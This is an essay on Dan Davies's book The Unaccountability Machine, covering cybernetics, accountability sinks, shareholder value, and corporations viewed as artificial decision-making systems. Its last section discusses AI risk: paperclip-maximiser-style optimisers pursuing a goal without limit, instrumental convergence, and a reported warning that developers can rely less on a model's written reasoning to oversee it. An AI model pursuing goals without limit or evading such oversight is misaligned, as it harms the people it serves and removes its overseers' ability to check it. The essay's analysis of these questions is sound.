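# Dan Davies on corporations and markets as artificial decision-making systems

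## Dan Davies and the organisation as an artificial intelligence

Dan Davies is a former regulatory economist at the Bank of England who then worked as an analyst for several investment banks. His publisher, Profile Books, lists the LIBOR rate-rigging scandal and the collapse of Anglo Irish Bank among the affairs he dealt with. He now writes a newsletter called "Back of Mind". His book *The Unaccountability Machine* came out in Britain in April 2024 and in the United States in 2025. It is about a familiar kind of bad outcome, in which a company, a ministry or a market produces a result that everyone involved says they did not want, and nobody can be found who decided on it. Davies explains such results with management cybernetics, the study of how organisations regulate themselves through information and feedback, which the British consultant Stafford Beer founded. Part of the book concerns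 economics and the doctrine that managers should run a company to enrich its shareholders, and the whole argument depends on a claim about what organisations are.

### The claim

In a passage on Hachette's page for *The Unaccountability Machine*, Davies writes that a corporation or a government department "isn't a conscious being, but it is an ...", because it can take decisions "completely distinct from the intentions of any of the people who compose it". He credits the idea to Beer, who argued in the 1950s that people should regard organisations this way.

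One of his cases is Fox News, which broadcast false stories about voting machines and faced a lawsuit from their maker, Dominion. As the book blog A Working Library retells it, nobody at Fox seems to have made an explicit decision to lie. At some point somebody had declared, or strongly implied, that only audience figures mattered, and the later choices followed from that. Individual people chose what to put on air, but no one had adopted the resulting policy of running the story for as long as it held the audience, and that is enough for Davies's argument.

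In Nicholas McCay's interview *Dan Davies, "The Unaccountability Machine"*, Davies says that a system is not conscious and so has no incentives, only "consistent patterns of response to stimuli". He does not think a firm has a mind, with experiences and wants of its own. He also does not think it works like a computer program, with written instructions that someone could follow from start to finish. Beer sorted systems by how much an observer can know about them, as Ed Smith explains in his New Statesman review, *The end of accountability* (2024). A factory machine is a clear box, whose workings are open to inspection. A muddy box has a few hidden workings. Large organisations are black boxes, which are too complex for anyone, including the people who run them, to understand from the inside, so an observer has to learn from what goes in and what comes out.

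This leaves a rather thin notion of intelligence. A motorway jam also has effects that no driver intended, and nobody calls it intelligent. The difference must be that a firm makes decisions. It takes in information and selects one course among several, regularly enough for an observer to guess what it will do next time. Any arrangement of people, rules and machines that does this is a decision-making system, whether or not it is conscious. Many ordinary things qualify, perhaps even a thermostat. Whether "artificial intelligence" is a useful name for these systems depends on how much one can learn about organisations by treating them as decision-making systems.

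### Variety and Ashby's law

Cyberneticians measure a system's complexity by its variety, the number of different states it can be in. The law connecting variety with control comes from W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), and a small example shows why it holds. Suppose that six kinds of disturbance can strike a system, and that its controller sees which one has struck but has only two responses, A and B. Suppose also that under either response, the six disturbances lead to six different outcomes, labelled a to f.

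| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | a | b | c | d | e | f |
| Response B | d | e | f | a | b | c |

The controller's goal is the same outcome every time, but it has too few responses to achieve this. With two responses for six disturbances, it must use one response for at least three of them, and by assumption those three lead to different outcomes, so the minimum is three outcomes. In this table the controller can reach that minimum by answering disturbances 1 to 3 with A and the rest with B, which leaves only a, b and c. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. *Ashby Ch 11 — Requisite Variety*, a set of notes on Ashby's chapter, gives the same result in logarithms as V_O ≥ V_D − V_R, where V_O, V_D and V_R are the variety of the outcomes, disturbances and responses. To hold one outcome steady against all six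 disturbances, the controller needs at least six responses, and even six may fail if they are the wrong ones.

The assumption about outcomes matters more than popular accounts suggest. A controller has to match only the disturbances that call for different responses, and these may be far fewer than all the things that can happen. A roof, for example, keeps a room dry in rain, hail and snow with a single response. Davies, interviewed in Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), says that a control system needs at least as much complexity as the thing it controls, which is broader than the proof allows.

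Davies also acknowledges that nobody can measure variety in a human organisation. An electrical engineer can count kilobytes per second, but the amount of information in a company depends on the context, and any total would be too large to mean much. He replies that economists get plenty of use out of indifference curves without measuring anyone's preferences. That seems fair, but without measurements no one can use the law to calculate that a particular ministry is too small for its job. The law can still help people decide where to look when the ministry keeps failing.

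The place to look is usually the flow of information to the people in charge. They receive more than they can handle, so they "attenuate" it by summarising, categorising or leaving things out. They can also amplify their own capacity to understand what is going on outside. Andrew Curry, in a review for The Good Men Project, quotes Davies's remark that "you are always attenuating variety in some way or another", since even drawing a black box around a department is a way of ignoring its contents. This is not wrong in itself. Davies gives the example of a treasury secretary who has to finance a deficit and needs to know only that a bond market exists. The bond traders, one layer down, do not care how the trades settle, and the people who settle them do not care how the telephone network works. Problems arise when the summary leaves out something that mattered, or when the world becomes too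 complex for it. In a newsletter post of March 2025, excerpted in New Savanna's *Dan Davies* (2025), Davies applies the point to government, arguing that a regulator's model has to grow along with the system it represents, so a more complex economy has to spend a larger share of its resources on administration.

### Beer's five functions

Beer (1926–2002) came to these questions through the steel industry. After the Second World War he did operations research, which is applied mathematics for making industrial processes more efficient, and looked for bottlenecks in communication much as others looked for them on the production line. Munger's *The Tragedy of Stafford Beer* follows him from success at United Steel to his own consultancy, SIGMA, and then to Chile, where he ran Project Cybersyn, a network of telex machines and a computer for managing the economy under Salvador Allende. The coup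 of 1973 ended the project. Beer later withdrew to a stone cottage in Wales with no running water or telephone.

His main contribution to management was the viable system model, which he set out in *Brain of the Firm* (1972). It names five functions that an organisation needs to survive change, which Davies explains using an orchestra as an example. System 1 does the work, with musicians playing and other staff arranging bookings and transport. System 2 keeps the parts of System 1 from getting in each other's way, as the score and the conductor's beat do. System 3 manages the here and now, for example when the conductor asks for a quieter passage or more attack.

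An orchestra with these three functions could give a very good concert tonight, but it could not notice that audiences were beginning to expect more works by women, or that it would soon need different players. Detecting such changes is the job of System 4, the function that monitors the outside environment and anticipates conditions that System 1 has not yet met.

System 5 is necessary because Systems 3 and 4 give conflicting advice. An organisation that never responds to the outside world will fail, and so will one that reorganises itself every time something changes, so it needs "an ultimate court of appeal", as Davies puts it in the Salon interview. Beer called this identity, or philosophy. Identity is another way of attenuating variety, because an orchestra that knows what kind of orchestra it is can ignore most of the things it might do. Curry's example is the Aurora Orchestra, which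 holds that orchestral music is for everyone and sometimes plays familiar pieces without scores to make them fresh.

Davies uses the model to diagnose failures. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks paid too little attention to the growth of debt, and their channels to senior policy makers had weakened. There were plenty of warnings, he writes, but "none in a form that could be recognised as requiring action". Information does not count if it arrives too late or in a form nobody can act on. He also describes a "decerebrate" organisation, named after a cat whose brain a surgeon has partly disconnected. The cat can walk, eat and right itself, but it cannot generate its own responses to change. Davies gives a university as his example, and Smith wrote "UK government" in the margin beside the passage.

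These diagnoses are persuasive but easy to make in hindsight. One can blame almost any nasty surprise on a weak System 4, and the model has no measure of how much looking ahead would have been enough. Smith finished the book unsure that Beer deserved to be its hero. Much of what Davies takes from Beer seemed to Smith to be the old conservative idea of institutional wisdom.

### Accountability sinks

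Davies began his research with a different idea, the accountability sink. He describes it to Salon as a mechanism that yields a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner". Nobody affected by the decision can reach anyone able to change it. *The Unaccountability Machine, by Dan Davies* (nehrlich, 2024) quotes an extract from the book that gives the image behind the name, "a handy sink into which negative feedback can be poured" without affecting anything. The standard example is the airline gate attendant who tells a passenger that someone with more frequent-flyer points has taken the seat. The attendant can only apply the rule, and whoever wrote the rule will never hear the complaint.

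Davies connects this to what he calls the fundamental law of accountability: a person can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as they are able to change it, and vice versa. *Accountability Sinks*, a post on Martin Sustrik's blog 250bpm, reprints a grim example Davies uses that shows how the two ideas fit together. In April 1999 a KLM flight from Beijing brought 440 ground squirrels to Schiphol airport without import papers. Nobody could send them on to the customer in Athens or back to Beijing, so staff, on the orders of a Dutch government department, put them through an industrial shredder designed for newborn chicks. KLM later called the order unethical but said that its employees had acted "formally correctly". The workers had no authority over the rule, and the officials who could have changed it did not see the squirrels. Davies points out that the only safeguard was an unspoken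 hope that the workers would disobey if the result looked grotesque enough, but that people who follow orders 99 times do not suddenly start acting independently on the hundredth.

Davies opens the book with the hypothesis that modern organisations tend to restructure themselves to reduce personal responsibility until a crisis comes, though Smith notes that Davies soon softens it. Davies had planned an angrier book. After about a year of writing he had what he calls "an attack of intellectual honesty" and accepted that no industrial society can run on individuals taking every decision and answering for it personally, and that in a courtroom one wants the judge to defer to a written rule. Sustrik adds the example of academic tenure, which frees scientists from having to justify risky work. He also cites a 1991 collision on a Los Angeles runway that killed 35 people. Nobody punished the air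 traffic controller who had cleared two planes for the same runway, and her candid account helped investigators find the faults in the system around her.

An accountability sink can therefore be good, and Davies needs a way to tell the good ones from the bad. In the Salon interview, he focuses on feedback more than blame. He says that what has to come back is "not accountability per se" but the link through which people at the bottom can reach those who decide. The runway case is a good example, since sparing the controller kept information moving. Smith instead distinguishes accountability from responsibility. He was once chief selector for the England cricket team, and the selectors, who neither batted nor bowled, could hardly be accountable for a lost match, but they still felt responsible. If he is right, the fundamental law covers who can answer for a decision but omits much of what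 makes people decide carefully.

### The purpose of a system

If an organisation is a black box, its mission statement is weak evidence of what it is for. Beer's rule was that "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID). In a lecture at Valladolid, printed as *What is cybernetics?* (2002), he called this "bald fact" and a better starting point than anybody's good intentions. Davies ties purpose to System 5. He tells Salon that an organisation defines its purpose when it sets the principles for weighing present information against what it expects in the future. Its purpose can therefore be found in the trade-offs it makes. If a company's directors praise research in every annual report but cut the research budget in every bad quarter, the budget is better evidence of the company's purpose than the reports.

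Other people use the slogan more aggressively. In *Systems*, Anil Dash (2024) advises starting by assuming that a system's outputs are "precisely what it was designed to do". Scott Alexander attacked this usage in 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. By the same reasoning, he wrote, the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients, the purpose of the Ukrainian military is to get stuck in a stalemate with Russia, and the purpose of New York's buses is to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital and the army are partly failing at something hard, and the carbon dioxide is a side effect. He complained that, in practice, people who quote the slogan pick the worst thing a system does and call it the system's one true purpose.

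Alexander's follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, responds to the slogan's defenders. One of them retreated to a milder version of the rule, that there is no point in saying a system has a purpose it constantly fails to achieve. Alexander replied with the example of Iran's intelligence service, which constantly fails to keep Israeli agents out of the nuclear programme. Observers still need to assume that the service is trying to stop those agents in order to predict correctly what it will do, such as vetting staff and intercepting messages.

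The best reply comes from Nelson Elhage, on his blog nelhage (2025), who noticed that people mean two different things by POSIWID. Some use it as advice to study what a system actually does, as a programmer checks whether a subsystem really writes to the log or is only supposed to. Others mean that persistent harm is evidence of somebody's hidden intent. Elhage considers the advice useful but nearly a truism, and the inference to hidden intent a heuristic that people can overuse. Alexander's examples mainly count against the inference. Davies doesn't need that inference, and it would weaken his argument that an organisation's decisions can differ from everyone's intentions, including secret ones.

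The Iranian case is still awkward for the descriptive reading, because a list of results would leave out the spy-hunting. Counting a system's responses as well as its results avoids this problem. One of Alexander's commenters, Jared Peterson, cites the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who held that one deduces a system's purpose by watching its behaviour for a while. He adds that some systems adapt when people push against them and carry on towards the same end. This suggests testing how a system responds to a change. If the hospital had a better drug, it would cure more patients, and nobody there would try to keep the rate at two-thirds. If electric buses replaced the diesel ones, the service would carry on, and nobody would try to bring back the lost emissions. But the Iranian service can be expected to meet each new infiltration with more vetting. On this account, a system's purpose is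 whatever it keeps working back towards after a disturbance, which is close to what Davies means by consistent patterns of response.

Alexander accepts that black-box analysis may suit cyberneticians as a method, and that it makes sense to speak of the purpose of an undesigned system with no humans in it. He objects to using "purpose" this way in everyday language, and he has a point, since most people take the word to mean intention. Beer himself held that the observer ascribes a purpose to a system. He once waited a long time for a car repair because the manufacturer kept few spare parts and moved them from garage to garage. The company may have seen this as a way to tie up less capital, but Beer saw a system for not supplying spare parts. Anyone who uses POSIWID to infer a corporation's purpose therefore needs to say whose view they are taking and which disturbances they have watched the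 corporation recover from.

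## How profit maximisation gives a firm goals of its own

Davies's case that a firm acquires goals of its own can be stated as four premises. First, a target at the top of an organisation produces decisions that nobody explicitly takes. Second, accounts and profit targets filter out harms that have no price. Third, the doctrine of shareholder value, which holds that managers should run a company to make its shareholders richer, lets one signal override the rest. Fourth, debt and the threat of takeover penalise managers who pursue anything else. If all four hold, a firm has a goal in roughly the fullest sense that a system without a mind can, because it will keep returning to profit after a disturbance even when the people inside it would rather do something else.

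### A target at the top

At Fox News the target was audience size. A producer might have to choose between a segment repeating the false story about Dominion's voting machines and one casting doubt on it. If viewers drifted away the last time a guest cast doubt, the producer can tell which segment is safer without being told to lie or even having an opinion about the machines. Many such choices, all made to keep the audience large, add up to the channel's policy.

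Prospect reported that Dominion sued Fox in Delaware for $1.6 billion. Fox settled for nearly $800 million. A commentator in The Fulcrum's *Fox News defamation settlement* pointed out that Fox acknowledged the court's rulings that certain claims were false but did not have to retract the claims or apologise, and doubted that the channel would stop fitting news to its audience. The same would follow from Davies's account, since the payment makes one kind of story more expensive but does not change the audience target.

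Fox is an imperfect example, though. Rupert Murdoch, who co-founded the channel, could presumably have stopped the stories with a phone call. Under Davies's fundamental law, anyone able to change a decision is accountable for it. The settlement also spared Fox a trial over what its people had known.

A 2017 YouTube scandal is a better example. Davies describes it in a passage in Goodreads' *The Unaccountability Machine Quotes*. Parody cartoons of beloved characters burning down houses or undergoing painful dentistry reached small children more often than the adults they were meant for. Executives at the parent company were sometimes horrified, but somebody had made "engagement" the purpose of the system, and somebody else had chosen the methods for achieving it. Hidden intent is a poor explanation of an outcome that appalled the people in charge. In a review that Mill (2024) quotes in *Cybernetics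 is the science of the polycrisis*, Henry Farrell similarly argues that Meta can dampen huge amounts of human conversation in pursuit of its business model without deliberately silencing anyone.

Davies also applies the idea to banks. While working on an earlier book about fraud, *Lying for Money*, he looked into why so few bankers went to jail after the financial crisis. In *The Unaccountability Machine*, he writes that "all the top executives had to do was set unrealistic profitability targets" and spend too little on lawyers and compliance. This could describe an innocent mistake or a deliberate plan. An executive who sets a target that staff can reach only by cheating may know that they will cheat, and avoid writing it down. The lack of an explicit decision is therefore weak evidence that nobody intended the result.

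### What the accounts leave out

A target does harm through what it leaves out. Davies argues, in a passage that nehrlich quotes, that choosing what to measure also means choosing what to ignore. Data supports everything in the resulting model, while whatever the model omits looks soft and "difficult to quantify". People then treat the model's answer as an objective fact, although it rests on many assumptions.

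Stafford Beer told a story in which the London department store Selfridges worked out which part of its building made the most profit per square foot. It was the lavatories, which had coin-operated cubicles. For some reason, Beer (1997) remarks, the store did not turn itself into "a gigantic public convenience". Somebody at Selfridges knew what a department store was for and had the authority to disregard the figure. Problems arise when the figure looks reasonable and nobody has that authority.

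A Working Library retells Davies's example of how this happens, in which a hospitality company cuts its cleaning staff. A guest arrives to find no room ready, and the clerk can offer a voucher but cannot reach whoever decided on the cut. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hotel group saves 200,000 on cleaners but loses 260,000 in profit from lost bookings. Part of the loss falls on the group's events unit, because conference organisers go elsewhere, and the rest comes a year later when guests do not return.

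| Invented figures | Housekeeping, this year | Events unit, this year | Room bookings, next year | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | +200,000 | 0 | 0 | +200,000 |
| Profit lost on bookings | 0 | −110,000 | −150,000 | −260,000 |
| Net effect | +200,000 | −110,000 | −150,000 | −60,000 |

The housekeeping manager sees only the first column, where the cut looks right. The head of events sees a bad year with many possible causes. By the time room bookings fall, the housekeeping manager may have collected a bonus and moved to another job. If head office responds to the fall by asking every unit for more savings, housekeeping will probably cut more cleaners.

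The group in this example is failing to maximise profit. It is raising a reported figure that no longer tracks profit, and its shareholders would want to know. Better accounts could fix that. But if the lost bookings came to only 150,000, the cut would be profitable for the whole group, and no improvement in its accounting would show anything wrong, even though the guests would have waited just as long in the lobby. The accounts reflect their wasted evenings only if they book less. So accounts can miss both harm to the firm's profit and harm to its customers, and a firm that pursues only profit has a reason to uncover only the first.

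### One signal above the rest

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of putting profit first in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), an essay for the New York Times Magazine. He mocked businessmen who talked about the "social conscience" of business, and wrote that business has "one and only one social responsibility", which is to increase its profits while staying within "the rules of the game" (quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Shareholder Capitalism’s Ugly Legacy*, 2020). People often leave out the condition about rules, but Elrick and Thies point out that Friedman assumed law, competition and honest dealing would constrain the pursuit of profit.

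Davies is interested in how a rule of maximising profit affects the information a firm uses. Suppose a firm needs a profit of at least 8 million to keep its investors content, and has three plans that would bring in 8.5, 9.5 and 10 million. If profit is a constraint, all three plans are acceptable, and the managers can choose among them using whatever else they know, such as what the staff have told them about safety. If the firm is a maximiser, a system that pushes one measured quantity as high as it can with no built-in stopping point, the managers have to choose the third plan. Anything else they know about the plans is useless for the decision, so they have little reason to keep collecting it. Davies told Salon that the economist Herbert Simon used to describe profit as a constraint on a company and not its goal.

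Managers liked the change partly because watching a single number gave them far fewer things to think about, which Davies says "solved a huge problem" in a very complicated world. Cory Doctorow is more critical of the same change in Pluralistic's *There's no such thing as "shareholder supremacy"* (2024), where he says Friedman treated the qualitative questions about a company's duties as noise and removed them.

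It is doubtful that Friedman's essay caused any of this. Cheffins (2020), in *Stop Blaming Milton Friedman!*, observes that the essay never used the phrase "shareholder value" and changed few minds at first. In 1981 the chairman of the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, said that companies had moved beyond the theory that they should serve only shareholders. A 1983 study of senior managers at a dozen leading corporations found that they were not very concerned about share prices and cared much more about their companies' long-term survival. Attitudes had changed by the time Kay (1995), in *The customer corporation*, found it odd that business people described themselves as selfish and narrow, which only their enemies used to do.

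Cheffins attributes the change first to hostile takeovers in the mid-1980s and then to executive pay. Between 1990 and 1999, share-based pay rose from 20 to 60 per cent of chief executives' pay at large American public companies. This account weakens the case for blaming an idea, but it does little damage to Davies's argument, because he holds that investors used the buyout boom to discipline managers. However, it does mean that much of his argument depends on enforcement.

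### Debt, takeovers and the decerebrate firm

In a leveraged buyout, a buyer pays for a company mostly with borrowed money, and the company is then responsible for the debt. Davies calls debt an underappreciated "information-processing technology" because it reduces everything a company might ask about itself to "Can we service the debt?" In another invented example, a firm makes 100 million a year before interest, after spending 15 million on studying markets it does not yet serve. If it has no debt, a year in which it makes only 70 million is unpleasant. If it owes 80 million in interest, the same year leaves it 10 million short. Cutting the research would raise its earnings to 85 million, enough to pay the interest, without any current customer noticing.

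The threat of a buyout also affects firms that are never bought. A manager who spends on things investors cannot see risks a lower share price, which attracts bidders who will replace the manager. Cheffins quotes the head of Procter & Gamble as saying in 1987 that takeovers had made immediate shareholder value "appear to be the basic purpose of a business enterprise". In 1983, when the corporate raider T. Boone Pickens bid for Gulf Oil, he declared himself "dedicated to the goal of enhancing shareholder value". shiftbook, in *Primacy (revised)*, counts this among the earliest recorded uses of the phrase. Britain was ahead of America. Johnston finds in *The Dawn of Shareholder Value* that the British government had accepted hostile takeovers by 1954.

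The pressure weakens two of the functions in Beer's viable system model. The company can still manage today's business, often very well. But the people who look ahead have lost their budget, and nobody inside the firm has the authority to weigh the future against the present, because share price has already settled the matter. The firm is now in the state of Davies's decerebrate cat. Beer had used a similar image in 1960. Hancock (2024), in *Spontaneity and Control*, quotes him comparing a fully automatic factory to "an animal whose nervous system stops at the cerebellum". Beer's factory had never had a brain, and he hoped to make one out of a colony of water fleas. Davies's companies had one and lost it. He calls middle managers the brains of the firm and says that the past fifty years went on "cutting out bits of the cerebellum". (The anatomy is loose, as the cerebellum is the part that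 Beer's animal keeps.)

A firm in this state can look healthy for years. According to nehrlich's summary of the book, companies without much foresight did better than cautious rivals in the calm decades from the mid-1980s to 2007, because they were not paying for capacity they did not need. Annual borrowing for leveraged buyouts rose from $71 billion in 2003 to $669 billion in 2007, according to O'Reilly's *From Innovators to Undertakers*. Davies regards the financial crisis that followed as the point at which companies and governments had cut out too much of their ability to process information.

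Defenders of buyouts think they removed waste. Utopia, You Are Standing in It's *Milton Friedman on the social responsibility of business*, which follows the finance professor Michael Jensen, says that the deals of the 1980s made money by reducing slack and shrinking oversized headquarters. Edmans (2019) offers some support, citing a study of American takeovers from 1980 to 2005 in which shareholders of the target companies gained significantly. He also argues that the takeover of Cadbury led to a modernisation that secured its Bournville factory and to a pay deal that the union praised, though he grants that this is one example. But share prices can't settle whether buyouts removed waste, because investors who pay more for a company with a smaller headquarters may have spotted waste or may have no idea what the people there did. A comparison of how more and less indebted firms of the same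 kind came through a shock would be better evidence.

### Whether a market can have a goal

Davies extends the argument from firms to the whole economy, which he regards as an information-processing system. In the Goodreads selection, he suggests that if this makes every corporation an artificial intelligence, people who fear runaway AI should have started worrying roughly two hundred years ago.

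The classic account of markets as information processors comes from Friedrich Hayek, an economist whose politics were opposed to Beer's. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and everyone who uses tin economises without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it. Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023) quotes Hayek's remark on "how little the individual participants need to know" to act correctly. A price thus attenuates information very efficiently. Hayek heard Beer speak at a symposium in Illinois in 1960 and, according to Beer's diary, found his approach a revelation. Hancock argues that both men believed nobody could ever know an economy completely.

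In a line from his book that Andrew Curry quotes for The Good Men Project, Davies calls it "striking" that economists went on to ignore most of the work in information theory. He also accuses some economists of responding to gaps between their models and the world by proposing policies to make the world fit the models. In his New Statesman review, Smith wonders whether economics deserves so much of the blame, or whether it was itself harmed by a wider faith in scientific-looking methods. Economists have also criticised Hayek from within his own framework. A VoxEU column argues that because prices carry useful information, traders have an incentive to extract it in ways that can destabilise the market. For instance, when house prices rise, people may buy because they expect further rises, and their buying then pushes prices up.

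A market doesn't have a goal in the sense that a firm does. If a mine closes, the higher price of tin cuts demand and draws in new supply until the shortage ends. This is a kind of regulation, much like a thermostat's, except that nobody has set the target. A company's board can decide to accept lower profits for five years to enter a new business, but nobody can make such a decision on behalf of the tin market. Hayek thought this a virtue, and called market order an order "which is not made by anybody".

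When politicians say that the bond market has left them no choice, they are treating many separate trades as if they were a ruling. Davies calls the market "a fantastic accountability sink" for this reason. Managers who leave their company's purpose to the market are likewise deferring to something that produces prices but has no function for setting purposes.

### Objections to the premises

Saying that a firm has a goal is useful only if it predicts something that a list of people's motives would miss. A sceptic can accept every fact so far and still see only individual motives, since chief executives own shares and want the price to rise, producers want to keep their jobs, and the hotel manager wants a bonus. Davies doesn't dispute that people have these motives. The most obvious thing a corporate goal might help predict is what happens when the people change. If a kinder manager takes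 over housekeeping with the same budget and bonus, the cleaners will probably still lose their jobs, or the manager will. Where one owner can change the target, as perhaps at Fox, that owner's motives explain more than the firm's structure does. The case for a corporate goal is strongest for companies with scattered shareholders and managers who come and go.

It is also fairly clear that firms do not strictly maximise profit. In *AI in Corporate Governance*, Nikolov, Schuerhoff and Wagner trained a machine on many companies' investment and financial decisions to see whether it could recover the objective behind them. Most standard economic models did not fit. Managers behaved as if capital cost less than it does, and were imperfectly aligned with shareholder value. Davies can reply that he needs only a steady push towards a number, and that a firm can push hard and still miss, as the hotel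 group did. But the direction of the error is a problem for him, because a company that underestimates the cost of capital will tend to invest more than a strict maximiser would, which does not look much like underinvesting in its future to please shareholders.

The law constrains managers less than many of them believe. Davies tells Salon that it is "simply not true" that there is a duty to maximise shareholder value. According to a legal argument on branden.me, shareholders do not even own the corporation. They own shares, which are contracts that give them limited rights, much as bondholders and employees have contracts. Doctorow agrees that no law put profit above everything else, though he thinks courts gradually came to act as if one did.

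If directors are free not to maximise profit, one might expect more of them to use that freedom. Davies has to answer that other pressures stop them. The management scholar Jerry Davis (2020) lists several, including stock analysts, hedge funds, share-based pay and the threat of takeover, and concludes that listed companies inevitably put share price first. "Inevitably" seems too strong, given the managers of 1983. These pressures are also much weaker for a family firm with no debt, and Davis notes that the number of listed companies in the United States has halved since 1997. The argument therefore applies to companies with particular kinds of ownership and finance, and a company can move in or out of that group.

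Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology and AI, raises the separate difficulty that a company can increase its share value without benefiting its shareholders. A shareholder may drink water that the company pollutes, or be a locked-in customer whom it overcharges. Most investors also own shares in several competing firms. Suppose an investor holds 1 per cent of company A and 1 per cent of company B, and A gains 30 million in value through a manoeuvre that reduces B's value by 50 million. The investor gains 300,000 on A and loses 500,000 on B, and so is 200,000 poorer even though A's managers followed the doctrine exactly.

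This counts against the doctrine of shareholder value but supports Davies's argument. Defenders of the doctrine can usually say that a company serves its owners' interests. In Drexler's cases, the company raises its share price at the expense of the owners whose interests that price is supposed to represent, because that company's share price is the only information its managers get about them. A diversified investor would have good reason to ask A to stop, but A's managers' bonuses would still depend on A's share price.

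## Other writers who call corporations artificial intelligences, and their critics

Several writers noticed similarities between corporations and AIs before Davies did, but they disagree about what the two have in common. Some say that both pursue a goal without limit. For example, a company that keeps raising its share price after its own shareholders would want it to stop is close to the machine that people worried about AI have in mind. Others are more interested in the power of both to act without being human, or in the way both compress information. An objection to one of these claims may not apply to the others.

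### A goal pursued without limit

In *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of a talk he gave in Leipzig in December 2017, the science fiction writer Charles Stross (2018) calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He argues that machines like the paperclip maximiser have existed for centuries. In this standard thought experiment about runaway AI, a machine can improve itself but cannot change its goal of making paperclips, so it ends up converting all the metal in the solar system. A brewer and a car maker have different aims, but both need revenue to avoid bankruptcy or takeover by a bigger firm. AI researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for this tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means. Stross thinks employees do not prevent it, because a firm can replace them much as a body replaces its cells.

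Stross's main example is the car industry. Selling cars in large numbers requires fuel, roads and laws that keep pedestrians out of the way, so the industries involved lobby for all of these. Ernest Marples, the British transport minister behind the railway cuts of the 1960s, made a fortune from shares in a motorway builder. Stross counts about one and a quarter million road deaths a year as a side effect. He grants that the car industry alone is not a pure maximiser, and that it resembles one only when combined with the oil companies, road builders and insurers. He also says that real corporations have several agendas at once, including their stated business, profit, expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge. This describes actual firms better than a single directive would, but it weakens the analogy, because the paperclip machine is frightening precisely because it has no other goals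 to weigh against making paperclips.

Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, made a similar argument the same month in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, published on BuzzFeed. He begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI whose job is to pick strawberries, and which might destroy civilisation to make room for more of them. Chiang thinks technology companies already behave like this and lack insight, the ability to recognise one's own condition. A person carried away by a goal may stop when a friend or a therapist points it out. He argues that people have already built machines without that ability, and "we just call them corporations", a line quoted in the blog post *Ted Chiang on the similarities between civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley*.

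Chiang argues that billionaires fear a superintelligent AI would stop at nothing because that is how they run their own businesses. Cory Doctorow, on Boing Boing (2017), attributes the same idea, that the fear is projection, to Stross. Stross does call Musk "mirror-blind", but he also warns that true AIs would change too fast for the law to keep up, so he isn't using the comparison with companies to dismiss the danger.

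### Whether the likeness makes AI less worrying

Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. He accepts Chiang's comparison and extends it. Evolution optimises for reproductive fitness, politics for electability and capitalism for money, and a superintelligent AI would be another non-human optimiser. Such a system can contain the knowledge that people value something and still not act on it. Facebook's staff, for example, know that people enjoy friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to use that knowledge.

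Alexander argues that this likeness does not show that fear of AI is mistaken. He points out that fusion power stations would resemble stars, yet nobody infers from the existence of stars that fusion power is impossible. If anything, the likeness should make critics of capitalism more worried about AI, because it gives them a real example of a non-human optimiser doing harm. Alexander also argues that the psychology of technology billionaires cannot explain where the theory of AI risk came from, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it before Silicon Valley took it up. Even a correct explanation of why Musk is afraid would not settle whether he is right.

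Some of Alexander's commenters thought he had missed Chiang's point. One of them, komponisto, read Chiang as saying only that capitalism is dangerous for the reasons billionaires give for fearing AI, which is no argument against AI risk. That is a fair reading of much of the essay, but another commenter quoted a passage in which Chiang calls superintelligence so poorly defined that one could just as well imagine it as a mathematician endlessly proving obscure theorems. Chiang therefore did doubt the danger, and Alexander's reply succeeds against that part of the essay.

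More recent critics of capitalism have been more willing to accept that AI is dangerous. In September 2026, Leigh Phillips argued in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* against people on the left who dismiss the alarm as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that flatters the industry by exaggerating its power. Nick Couldry, who writes about media and data, went further that November in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism*. He takes seriously the resignations of David Robinson from OpenAI and Jacob Coxon from Anthropic over risks to human survival. He also cites a post in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that the company can rely less and less on a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing.

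Couldry asks why, after such a warning, Pachocki proposed only to pace the development of self-improving AI. Pachocki's reason was that OpenAI could not otherwise stay at the frontier. Couldry concludes that developing very powerful computation almost entirely for profit, national competition and efficiency makes a profound misalignment with human life inevitable. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision three weeks later to hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Couldry acknowledges the decision but doubts that companies will show such restraint when more money is at stake.

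Couldry's claim is of a different kind from Stross's. Couldry is saying that a company's goals shape the AI it builds, which could be true even if companies and AIs had nothing in common. One could test this by asking which problems would remain if a public laboratory built the same systems. Pachocki's difficulty in reading a model's reasoning probably would, although a public laboratory might be in less of a hurry. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, call for separating the problems that come from the technology from those that come from capitalism, but they hold that political and economic systems are the main influence on how people develop and use AI.

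### Agents made of people

In *The Handover*, the political theorist David Runciman (2023) describes modern states and corporations as artificial agents that people began building in the seventeenth century. For him, their power to act is what matters. He starts from Thomas Hobbes, who in *Leviathan* (1651) called the state an "Artificiall Man" and compared it to a watch. Runciman denies that this makes the state exactly an AI. Hobbes thought that groups tended to be stupider than their members, and he wanted a state that would work even with fools in charge. The state's decisions have superhuman reach, but its thinking is not superhuman. Davies's account requires a little more than the power to act, because his firms have to take in information and select a course of action.

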